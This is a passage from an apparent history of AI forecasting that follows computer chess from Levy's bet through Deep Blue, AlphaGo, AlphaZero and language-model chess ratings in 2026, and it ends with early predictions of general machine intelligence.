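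This was a large sum for Levy, who recalls in *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levy's Bet* that he was earning £895 a year. Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, of the University of California, later joined the other side, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki the stakes more than doubled. The usual figure for the total is £1,250.

Some accounts, including *David Levy (chess player)* (2017), say McCarthy and Michie predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1978. In Levy's own version, they predicted only that one would beat Levy, who became an international master, one step below grandmaster, in 1969. Beating him was a much easier target than Simon's. The bet's terms were also clear. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match under tournament conditions within ten years, so he could lose the occasional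 game and still win the bet.

In 1973, halfway through the bet, Levy was even more confident. He wrote that he would clearly win, and would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, because of the "lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades". He also wrote that he was tempted to speculate that no program would earn the international master's title before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

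### The matches of 1977 and 1978

Until 1977 Levy saw no point in playing a formal match, because no program was good enough. He changed his mind when Northwestern University's Chess 4.5 began to do well, as he explains in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Its successor ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers of the day. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reported that the Northwestern program had finished ahead of all-human fields in the Minnesota Open and in the B division of a Californian tournament, a section for middling club players.

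Levy played three programs before the deadline, according to a summary of the matches on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site. In 1977 he played two-game matches against Chess 4.5 and the Soviet program Kaissa. He won the first game of each and stopped because he could no longer lose the match. In August 1978 he beat Mac Hack 2–0. The last match, six games against Chess 4.7, began in Toronto later that month.

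The program did much better than its predecessors. It reached a winning position in one game, but Levy outplayed it in the endgame and drew. In the fourth game he tried the Latvian Gambit, a sharp and dubious opening, and lost. He won the other games and the bet. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly, according to a letter from Levy that the Chess Programming Wiki reproduces.

PaperBackSwap's summary gives the score as 4.5–1.5, while Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives 3.5–1.5. Both give the program 1.5 points, so they differ on whether Levy won a sixth game. The lower score is more likely, because with 3.5 points after five games he could not lose a six-game match, and he had already stopped two matches at that stage.

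### Why Levy won

The programs had improved enormously in ten years, but they had started far behind. An international master was normally rated 2300 or 2400, some 900 to 1,000 points above the programs of 1970. The Elo formula predicts a score of 1.5 out of five for a player about 150 points weaker than the opponent. Five games are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Levy's choice of a bad opening decided one of them, but the programs seem to have closed most of the gap. Levy wrote afterwards that he had been right in 1968, but that Chess 4.7 was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet.

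The two games in which Levy dropped points suggest that the program was still weak at long-term planning. It won the game that was full of immediate threats, which it could find by searching. In the other, it had a winning position but failed to win in the endgame, where a good plan may take more moves to show a result than the program could search.

Levy's extended forecast was less secure than he thought. In December 1989, a year and a few months after his extra ten years would have ended, the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in a match. McCarthy had allowed ten years for a program to beat Levy, and it took 21.

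### What the forecasters assumed

Simon and Newell knew more about programming than Dreyfus or Levy, and they had written a chess program. Dreyfus knew the published papers, mostly the early ones, but knew little about how programmers worked. Levy knew from his own games what it takes to beat a strong player. This was probably the most useful knowledge for a ten-year forecast, because he could use it to judge how far the programs still had to go.

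Simon and Dreyfus both thought that a machine would have to choose promising moves roughly as a person does. Simon believed that programmers could write down how people do this, but Dreyfus disagreed. Neither gave much weight to the possibility that a machine could do without it. Levy seems to have made a similar assumption in 1973, when he expected little improvement because there were no new concepts. That same year, the Northwestern programmers replaced selective search with full-width search, which improved whenever the hardware did. Levy won his bet, but his reasoning was a poor basis for predicting later progress.

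Papert came closest to seeing this. He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. That was the right question, but Papert could not tell from it how long he would have to wait.

Levy's forecast was the easiest to check because he named the player, the kind of contest and the deadline, and both sides had bet money on those terms. Simon's chess prediction was nearly as clear, and anyone could see in November 1967 that it had failed. Dreyfus set no date and did not say what would count as a significant development, so when Mac Hack beat him, he and Papert could still disagree about whether the game had refuted anything he had written.

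## 1978–1997: rising ratings and the defeat of the world champion

The program that won a game against David Levy in 1978 examined every legal move to a fixed depth, and most of its strong rivals soon did the same. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) divide the programmers of the time into an emulation camp, which wanted computers to play as people do, by reasoning about which moves deserved attention, and an engineering camp, which would use anything that worked on a computer. The emulators dominated while computer chess was mainly theory. The engineers took over in the 1970s, when they found that each additional ply of search raised a program's rating by about 200 points.

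### Why examining every move worked

A selective program saves time by skipping moves, but it may skip the right one. Suppose its filter keeps the right move 95% of the time (an invented and generous figure). The program will find a combination six plies deep only if the filter keeps all six moves, and the chance of that is 0.95^6, or about 74%. It would miss about a quarter of such combinations, any one of which could lose the game against a strong opponent.

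Alpha-beta pruning carries no such risk. With it, each extra ply multiplies the work by only about six. Programs also saved time by storing the positions they had already examined, as Mac Hack had done. Marsland (1986), in *Chess by Computer*, counted about 40 moves per position, so a search of six plies would cover 40^6 positions, or about four billion. Pruning could reduce that to roughly a million, which a fast computer might examine in the three minutes allowed for a move.

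After that, a faster computer searched deeper without anyone having to add more chess knowledge. The programmers of Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, had started with selective search. According to *A Short History of Computer Chess*, they found that the time it saved was often not worth the risk and gave it up when they got a faster machine.

Programs using the two approaches competed at the 1980 world computer championship in Linz. Belle, a special-purpose machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories, tied for first place with Chaos, which *Computer Chess and Search* describes as one of the few selective programs left. Belle won the play-off convincingly. One play-off is weak evidence that Belle's approach was better, but the ratings of the next few years supported the same conclusion.

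Full-width programs still made some absurd moves. In 1979, Belle had an easily won game against Chaos when its search found a line in which Black promoted a pawn and Belle had to give up its bishop for it. Any human player would have known that Black would then have too little left to win. Belle gave away a pawn, which delayed the promotion until just after the point where its search stopped, and it soon had to settle for a draw. Programmers call this kind of mistake the horizon effect. Turing's paper machine had made the same mistake when it gave up a rook, which pushed checkmate beyond the point where its search stopped.

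Programmers eventually brought some selection back. In 1987 ChipTest, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, won the North American computer championship with a technique called singular extension. Wherever a player had only one good reply, the program searched that line further than the rest. This was safer than Shannon's selective search because it left out no moves at the basic depth.

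### Thompson's experiments with Belle

Thompson ran two experiments in which Belle played against itself, to measure how much deeper search improved its play. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the design of both. In the first, published in 1982, the two sides were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. There were five matches of 20 games each, from depth 3 against depth 4 up to depth 7 against depth 8, and an extra ply added 246 rating points on average.

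In the second, published in 1983, Condon and Thompson had every version from 4 to 9 plies play 20 games against each of the others, for a total of 300 games. This time the average gain was 217 points per ply.

The rating points come from running the Elo formula backward. If a player scores a fraction s of the available game points, the rating difference is 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)). The four-ply version beat the three-ply version 16–4, so s is 0.8 and the difference is 241 rating points. The five-ply version beat the four-ply version 14.5–5.5, which gives a difference of 168 rating points.

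Twenty games are too few to measure such differences well. By Heinz's method, the 95% range around a score of 14.5 out of 20 runs from about 53% to 92%, so the true rating difference could be anything from 20 points to more than 400. He concluded that neither experiment was statistically significant and that a match needs at least 1,000 games. The small sample matters most for judging whether the gains shrink with depth. Condon and Thompson saw the gains shrink slightly in their second experiment but could not be sure of it. Heinz had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 plies, and found that the deeper side won less often and drew more often as the depth increased.

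Self-play may also overstate how much deeper search helps against people. The deeper version examines everything the shallower one does and a bit more, while a human may beat it with a long-term plan that neither version would find.

### A straight line through the ratings

Several programs earned ratings in human tournaments. Most of the figures below come from Hsu and colleagues, and Hitech's comes from Time's *In Chicago Playing Hitech Computer Chess*.

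| Machine | American rating | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.x (Northwestern University) | Passed 2000 | 1979 |
| Belle | Passed 2200 | 1983 |
| Hitech (Carnegie Mellon) | 2376 | About 1988 |
| Deep Thought (Carnegie Mellon) | 2552 | 1990 |
| Deep Blue (IBM) | Never rated; scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov | 1997 |

Deep Thought, the successor to ChipTest, had passed 2500 in August 1989, which won its builders a $10,000 prize. A forecaster at the end of that year could have used three dates on which a program first crossed a line: 2000 in 1979, 2200 in 1983 and 2500 in 1989. The first gap is 200 points in four years and the second is 300 points in six. Both come to 50 points a year, so the three points lie exactly on a straight line:

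rating = 2000 + 50 × (year − 1979)

The Deep Thought team put Garry Kasparov's record rating at about 2900. A rating that starts at 2000 in 1979 and rises 50 points a year reaches 2900 after 18 years, in 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May of that year.

The method looks better than it should because someone who already knew the answer chose these points. Other reasonable choices give slightly different dates. FIDE's list rated Kasparov at about 2800 in 1990, and using that figure as the target moves the date to 1995. Adding the rough estimate of 1400 for programs in 1970 also gives 1995. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* say that Cray Blitz reached a master's rating in 1981, before Belle, but using that date barely changes the result. The line can fairly be called accurate to within two or three years.

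In 1986 Levy graphed the performance of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extrapolated the trend to estimate when a program would defeat the world champion. His estimate was 1994, three years too early.

The method assumes that ratings will keep rising at the same rate. For that to happen, computers must keep getting faster, each extra ply must keep adding about the same amount of strength, and somebody must keep paying for the machines. It also assumes that a rating earned mostly against weaker players accurately predicts results against the champion, and that the champion doesn't improve much. Even then, equal ratings mean only an even chance in a match.

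Hsu and colleagues made a bolder extrapolation, based on speed instead of dates. They expected their next machine to examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. Each extra ply takes six times the work, so a 1,000-fold increase in speed adds nearly four plies, or almost 800 rating points at 200 points per ply. They added this to Deep Thought's recent level of about 2600 and projected a rating of 3400. They wrote that the machine would prevail over Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

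### What people expected

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that they "will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. One of them might turn down a game and say, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Hofstadter called this speculation and gave no date. He was wrong about what a program would need in order to win. After Deep Blue won a game from Kasparov in 1996, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

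Kasparov had good reason to be confident. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat them all (Haworth 2013, *Turing, Kasparov and the future*). In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in a tournament in California.

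In 1989 a French magazine, *Jeux & Stratégie*, asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. In Winter's translation in *Chess and Computers*, he replied "Ridiculous!" and added, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that no program would surpass human intelligence, which he said included intuition and imagination, and he asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. That October he easily won two games against an experimental version of Deep Thought. By 1990 he conceded that a machine examining a billion positions a second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the very best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. His "never" was wrong in principle, and he lost to a machine in 1997.

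Earlier champions had disagreed. On Moscow television in 1963, Vasily Smyslov said that a machine could not play better chess than a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human fantasy. Another grandmaster, Yuri Averbakh, thought it would take about 35 years to build a machine that could compete with masters and even grandmasters, but it took about 25. Bobby Fischer wrote in 1968 that a computer would probably become champion eventually, though he hoped not in his lifetime. A computer defeated the world champion in 1997, and Fischer lived until 2008.

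Programmers were as divided as the players. At a conference panel in 1984, Monty Newborn said a computer would be the supreme expert in five years. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, said it would happen around the end of the century, and Thompson said only that it was inevitable. Tony Marsland said it would never happen, or at least not until people knew the limits of human skill. Opinion had shifted by 1990, when Thompson (1990) noted in the preface to a book on computer chess that machines sold in ordinary shops now played at master level, and wrote that the defeat of the champion was in sight.

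The best survey dates from the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players named the year they expected a computer to defeat the world champion. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion, report the results from a book by Levy and Newborn. The mean answer, excluding those who said never, was 2005, and the median was about 2000. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than his own graph had predicted. In a 1993 reply, Hyatt changed his prediction to a later date, 2010–2020. He had spent years trying to teach a program to judge whether a passed pawn (one with no enemy pawns in its way) is a strength or a weakness, and he thought the solution was further off than people had believed.

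Ray Kurzweil, an inventor later known for his technological forecasts, extrapolated the ratings in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He expected a computer to beat the best human player by 2000, and in later accounts he gave the date as 1998. The forecast was right either way, though a win in any earlier year would also have satisfied "by 2000".

| Forecast made | Who | Champion beaten | Compared with 1997 |
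|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Newborn | About 1989 | 8 years early |
| 1986 | Levy, from his graph | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Levy, in the survey | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1989 | Survey median | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1990 | Deep Thought team | 1992 at the earliest | 5 years early |
| 1990 | Jim Adams, Association for Computing Machinery, in Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) | Within 4 years | 3 years early |
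| 1990 | Kurzweil | By 2000 | Correct |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | At least 13 years late |

None of these forecasts was as far off as Simon and Newell's, which was 30 years early. The most accurate forecasters mostly relied on the programs' ratings. Levy and Hyatt did worse when they relied on their knowledge of chess, because they could see exactly what programs still did badly and assumed that somebody would have to fix those weaknesses first.

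### Deep Blue

IBM hired Hsu, Anantharaman and Campbell, and their new machine, Deep Blue, took longer than they had hoped. In February 1996 it won its first game against Kasparov in Philadelphia but lost the match 4–2. The team rebuilt it for a rematch in New York in May 1997.

The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors controlling 480 chips that Hsu had designed for chess. The processors searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the chips. IBM usually gave its speed as 200 million positions a second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu reported in 2002 that it averaged 126 million during the match and typically reached a full-width depth of about 12 plies, searching critical lines much deeper. Thompson later recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title.

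Deep Blue's evaluation function scored about 8,000 features of a position, while Deep Thought's had about 120 adjustable parameters. Deep Thought's builders had set most of its weights automatically, by comparing its choices with those of masters in 900 games, but they did much of Deep Blue's tuning by hand. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against Deep Blue and pointed out its weaknesses. He and three other grandmasters also wrote its opening book, a store of prepared moves it could play without searching. Speed alone therefore did not explain its success, as Simon had said at the time.

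Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and they drew the next three. In the sixth, Kasparov allowed a knight sacrifice in the opening and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5. The sacrifice came from Deep Blue's opening book. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on the team, said years later that the team had added it that morning.

A score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating about 58 points above the opponent's. The 1990 projection implied a much larger gap. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought, which should have added three plies to its search and raised its rating above 3200. A player that far ahead of Kasparov would expect to score more than five points out of six. Six games are too few to settle the matter, but the last plies probably added less to the rating than the first ones had. *A closer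 look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online comparison of chess programs, puts Deep Blue at 2900, a figure it describes as a bit arbitrary.

### Kasparov's suspicion

The dispute began with the second game. Kasparov had a cramped position and offered some pawns, expecting the machine to take them, as computers usually did. Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead and then made a quiet bishop move that left him with no counterplay. He resigned on move 45. By the next day analysts had found that he could have forced a draw from the final position with repeated checks.

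Kasparov thought a person must have intervened, because he could not believe that a machine subtle enough to decline the pawns would then overlook a draw. Nautilus' *The Chess Cheat in the 21st Century* (2022) discusses this suspicion alongside the story of the Turk. At a press conference, Kasparov compared the game to Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal in the 1986 World Cup, which Maradona scored with his hand. He asked IBM for the machine's printouts.

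IBM denied that anyone had intervened during play. Its team had changed the program between games, as the rules allowed. The company later published the machine's logs online. It declined a third match and retired Deep Blue, which did not ease the suspicion.

The logs support IBM. By the team's account, Deep Blue at first gave its highest score to a queen move that went after the pawns. That score fell as the search went deeper, and after taking extra time the machine switched to the exchange. A sceptic could dismiss the logs because IBM produced them, but it is harder to dismiss that later programs on ordinary computers have chosen the same quiet bishop move without a grandmaster's help. The missed draw isn't evidence of human help either, because the series of checks extended beyond the machine's search and Kasparov had missed it too. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), he wrote that after twenty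 years his answer to whether Deep Blue had cheated was "no", although he still thought IBM had behaved badly.

Kasparov took a machine's moves for a person's, the reverse of the mistake the Turk's spectators had made. Like Poe in 1836, he decided that a certain kind of play needed a mind and concluded that a hidden person must be making the moves. No machine could play that way in Poe's time, but somebody had built one by 1997, so Kasparov misjudged what he was observing.

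Strong players had previously misjudged whether a person or a machine was choosing the moves. In 1980 organisers secretly entered Belle in a simultaneous display by the German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger, with a person relaying its moves. Belle won, and when asked afterwards, Pfleger had not noticed anything unusual about the game. Kasparov later looked at five games from the display and picked out Belle's at once. Haworth explains that he recognised it because the human players had made simple mistakes that a computer of the time would not make. Looking for such mistakes worked when computers played worse than grandmasters in most other respects, but it was much less useful against Deep Blue in 1997, when Kasparov was looking for signs of a human in moves that were simply good.

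## 1997–2026: Go, self-taught programs, and what chess mastery did not bring

Many early AI researchers had expected a champion chess machine to bring much more than victory at chess. In a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's account of the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s. These researchers were convinced that "certain great, underlying principles characterized all intelligent behavior". They thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other tasks.

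### Why chess seemed to hold the key

*Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (Newell, 1983) gives a reason for believing this. An intelligent system has to represent problems, solve them, recognise patterns and acquire knowledge, and Newell held that any intellectual task of sufficient scope requires all of these functions. If chess is such a task, anyone who builds a strong chess player will have built every part of an intelligent system.

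The argument assumes that a machine has to play chess the way people do. A person may need all of Newell's functions to play well, but a machine can find the same moves in other ways. Deep Blue's speed made up for a very limited ability to recognise promising moves. John McCarthy similarly wrote, in a passage reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others" and that programs substituted computation for understanding. He compared computer chess to geneticists giving up research to breed fruit flies for racing.

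Evidence from people was also available in 1955. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remarked, with hindsight, that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

Very little of Deep Blue was useful for anything but chess. Its special chips could only generate and score chess positions, and its opening book contained only chess moves. The IBM supercomputer it ran on could do other work, but IBM already sold that model to ordinary customers. By 1999 programs matched or beat the best people at many board games. Susan Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, pointed out that year that human players also learn, plan and combine several kinds of knowledge.

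### Moravec's observation

During the 1997 match, a member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov to watch the board and move Deep Blue's pieces. A small child can pick up a chess piece, but machines in 1997 still had great difficulty seeing and handling ordinary objects.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, he wrote, but it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people are still bad at it, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them.

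Others had come close to this idea. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1962 that the hard part might be matching the intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". In 1960, Herbert Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in jobs done in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

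Moravec's observation has serious limits as a forecasting rule. It is a generalisation from striking examples, and many tasks do not fit it. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and playing Go well was hard for both until 2015. The rule also cannot be used to predict when machines will master a given task.

Moravec's rule also depends on the programming methods of the time. People can't explain how they recognise a face, so in 1988 nobody could write good rules for a program to do it. Nobody has to write rules for a neural network, which adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit examples. From about 2012, such networks improved very quickly at identifying objects in photographs. A forecaster who relied on Moravec's rule would have expected that task to remain difficult.

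### A hundred years for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* recounts that *The New York Times* presented Go as the next challenge for computers in July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat. The article quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, who said it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. The reporter repeated the remark in a 2016 piece, which Deccan Herald reprinted. Hut's reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. That was a fair description of programs in 1997, but it was not evidence of how fast they would improve.

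Chess methods failed at Go for two reasons. The first was the size of the game tree. In 2002, Slashdot readers discussed a newspaper's estimate that a Go computer would need about 30,000 years to look as far ahead as Deep Blue could in three seconds of chess. The estimate is about right for a search of 14 plies without pruning. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves and a chess position about 38, so each ply multiplies the work of searching Go, relative to chess, by about 6.6. Multiplying three seconds by 6.6^14 gives roughly 28,000 years.

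The second reason was that nobody could write a good evaluation function. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting pieces, but every stone in Go is worth the same. The value of a Go position depends on which groups of stones will survive, and that may depend on fights that have hardly begun. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said in 1997 that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) repeated a newspaper's judgment that no program had progressed beyond the level of a casual player.

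In 2006 programmers found a way around the evaluation problem with a method they called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and counts how many each side wins. If one move leads to wins in 60 of 100 such games and another in 45, the program spends more time on the first. A decade after Deep Blue's victory, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that the new approach could take on strong human players. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, but it started with four extra stones.

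Several people made more precise forecasts than Hut's:

- In 1997 John Tromp, who later estimated the number of legal chess positions, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match by the end of 2010. He was a good amateur, not a professional. He won the bet in December 2010 with a 4–0 lead, then lost a rematch to a different program about a year later.
- In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote that a champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years. He expected it to rely mostly on brute force, as Deep Blue had.
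- In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a program might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. He added that he did not like making predictions.
- Also in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur grade a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

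### AlphaGo

Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He had seen the games against Fan, but the program had improved in the five months since. Afterwards he said that the match showed his own weaknesses and "not the weakness of humanity".

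AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One picked out promising moves. It first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and could then predict the human player's move 57% of the time. It improved further by playing against versions of itself. The other network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and so served as the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write by hand.

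AlphaGo used selective search, which Shannon had favoured in 1950, with a filter it had learned from examples. Hubert Dreyfus had doubted that a digital computer could pick out the interesting part of a board as people do. AlphaGo did it well enough to win while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

Hsu was therefore right about the date but mostly wrong about the method. Coulom and Bostrom knew the recent record, but their predictions were about eight years too late. Extrapolation had worked well for chess, where programmers kept the same basic method and computers got steadily faster. In Go, Bostrom extrapolated from programs without AlphaGo's networks, and he could not have predicted from their progress how much a new method would add.

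### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games. Its programmers gave it the rules, a search method and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a predicted result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, which follow the moves the network rates highly but also try some that it has neglected.
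2. It chooses a move, favouring those that the search visited most often.
3. When the game ends, the program labels every position with the result.
4. It adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts and its predicted results come closer to the real ones.

Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but 400 of the 800 simulations follow that move because it keeps leading to good positions. The adjustment pushes the probability towards 50%. Next time, the search starts with a better guess and can explore further down the tree.

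AlphaZero trained for nine hours on games generated by some 5,000 specialised processors, then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory for its hardware, no opening book and a fixed minute for each move, which prevented it from spending longer on difficult ones. DeepMind answered most of these objections in 2018 with a match of 1,000 games under more normal conditions. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Under the Elo formula, the first match implies a lead of 100 points and the second a lead of 52. The smaller lead gives the objections some support, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program.

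AlphaZero learned from experience, as Turing had hoped a chess machine would. It showed that a program could learn to play strongly, given the rules, a search method and a great deal of computing power. Learning wasn't necessary for strong play, since Deep Blue had already beaten the champion without learning from its own games, but it turned out to be the better method. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) notes that Stockfish's developers later replaced their handwritten evaluation function with a neural network.

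Searching ahead during a game has turned out to matter less than most programmers supposed. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero uses AlphaZero's approach, and one of its networks plays extremely well without search. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the network's rating as 2987, on a scale where Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730. But the network learned from games in which the program did search, so search still contributed to its strength.

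AlphaZero's method was much more general than Deep Blue's. The same program also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but it had to train a separate network for each game, so the one that had mastered chess could not play the other two.

### Language models at chess

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text. Their developers want them to handle almost any task someone can describe in words, and chess is only a small part of what they learn.

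Their early results were inconsistent. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 rating estimate of about 1750 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 mostly newer models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random, and most failed to win consistently. The models could retrieve the board position and a list of legal moves. Those that did not work through a problem step by step before answering won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% because they failed to follow the instructions. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 games.

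The difference is partly due to how testers presented the game. The older model continued a written record of a game, which resembles text in its training data, while Kolasani and colleagues gave no record of earlier moves.

In August 2025, eight language models played in a public chess tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data scientists. Jacobs reports in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete* that the rules banned chess engines and that the models received no list of legal moves. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The Federal's *OpenAI vs Grok vs Gemini in world's first AI chess tournament* reports that Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen and that Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, compared the play to children's games.

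The models of 2026 are much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton, had each model play 32 games against chess programs and placed the results on the rating scale of Lichess, an online chess site. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an unsigned leaderboard, uses a similar scale. In the largest test, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues had 39 models play 8,838 games against one another (*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026).

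| Source | Model | Chess rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen, August 2025 | o3 | About 1200 | His own estimate |
| Kolasani and colleagues | o3, low setting | 758 | Chess.com |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | Lichess |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | Lichess |
| chessbenchllm | GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | Lichess |
| Plomecka and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | Weakest model = 0 |
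| Plomecka and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | Weakest model = 0 |
| Plomecka and colleagues | o3 | 931 | Weakest model = 0 |

The models rated by Plomecka and colleagues played only one another, so their ratings do not show how they would do against people. One can try to convert the ratings using Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear in both large studies. Their Lichess ratings are 886 and 937 points higher than their ratings from Plomecka and colleagues. Adding those differences to Gemini 4 Carbon's 1648 gives about 2530 to 2590, close to the 2560 that Bhaskar and colleagues report for the median international master.

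But this conversion is unreliable. It would put GPT-6 Astra above 2300, while chessbenchllm gives it a rating of 1996 after 61 games. The best language models of late 2026 probably play at a level between a good club player and a master. They are still well below grandmasters, and much further below the best chess programs.

### Whether chess strength and general ability still come apart

Specialised programs can still be strong at chess without having any general ability. Leela's network is stronger than almost any person at chess and can't do anything else. Bhaskar and colleagues connected it to a small language model to make Queen, which plays at a rating of 2697 and explains its moves in English. Nearly all of Queen's chess ability came from Leela's network. When they replaced the network with a written description of the board at an early stage of training, the rating fell from 1782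 to 514, and the model lost every game. Novaknown overstates the drop in its headline by comparing the 514 with the finished model's rating.

Among general-purpose models, chess skill and general ability are related but far from identical. Plomecka and colleagues also rated their 39 models across ten games, including poker, bargaining and a word game. The models' chess ranking and overall ranking have a rank correlation of about 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Chess is one of the ten games, which raises the figure slightly, and skill at games is only a rough guide to general ability.

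The exceptions are large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the older o3 have similar overall ratings, 147 and 165, but their chess ratings are 50 and 931. Under the Elo formula, Opus 4.6 would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games of chess against o3. In checkers, which early programmers treated as a simpler relative of chess, their ratings differ by only about 100 points.

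## 1956–2016: forecasts of general machine intelligence and the first attempts to score them

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They assumed that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten researchers working for two months in 1956 could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. They did not predict when a machine would match people's general intelligence, but some of the field's founders soon did.

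### Dates from the founders

Muehlhauser traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources. The mathematician I. J. Good made four of the forecasts in the table, and he kept changing both what he was forecasting and the date.

| Made | Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 13 to 30 years, if within a century |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any work a man can do | Within 20 years |
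| 1962 | Good | A machine as able as a newborn genius, then an explosion of scientific progress | 1978 |
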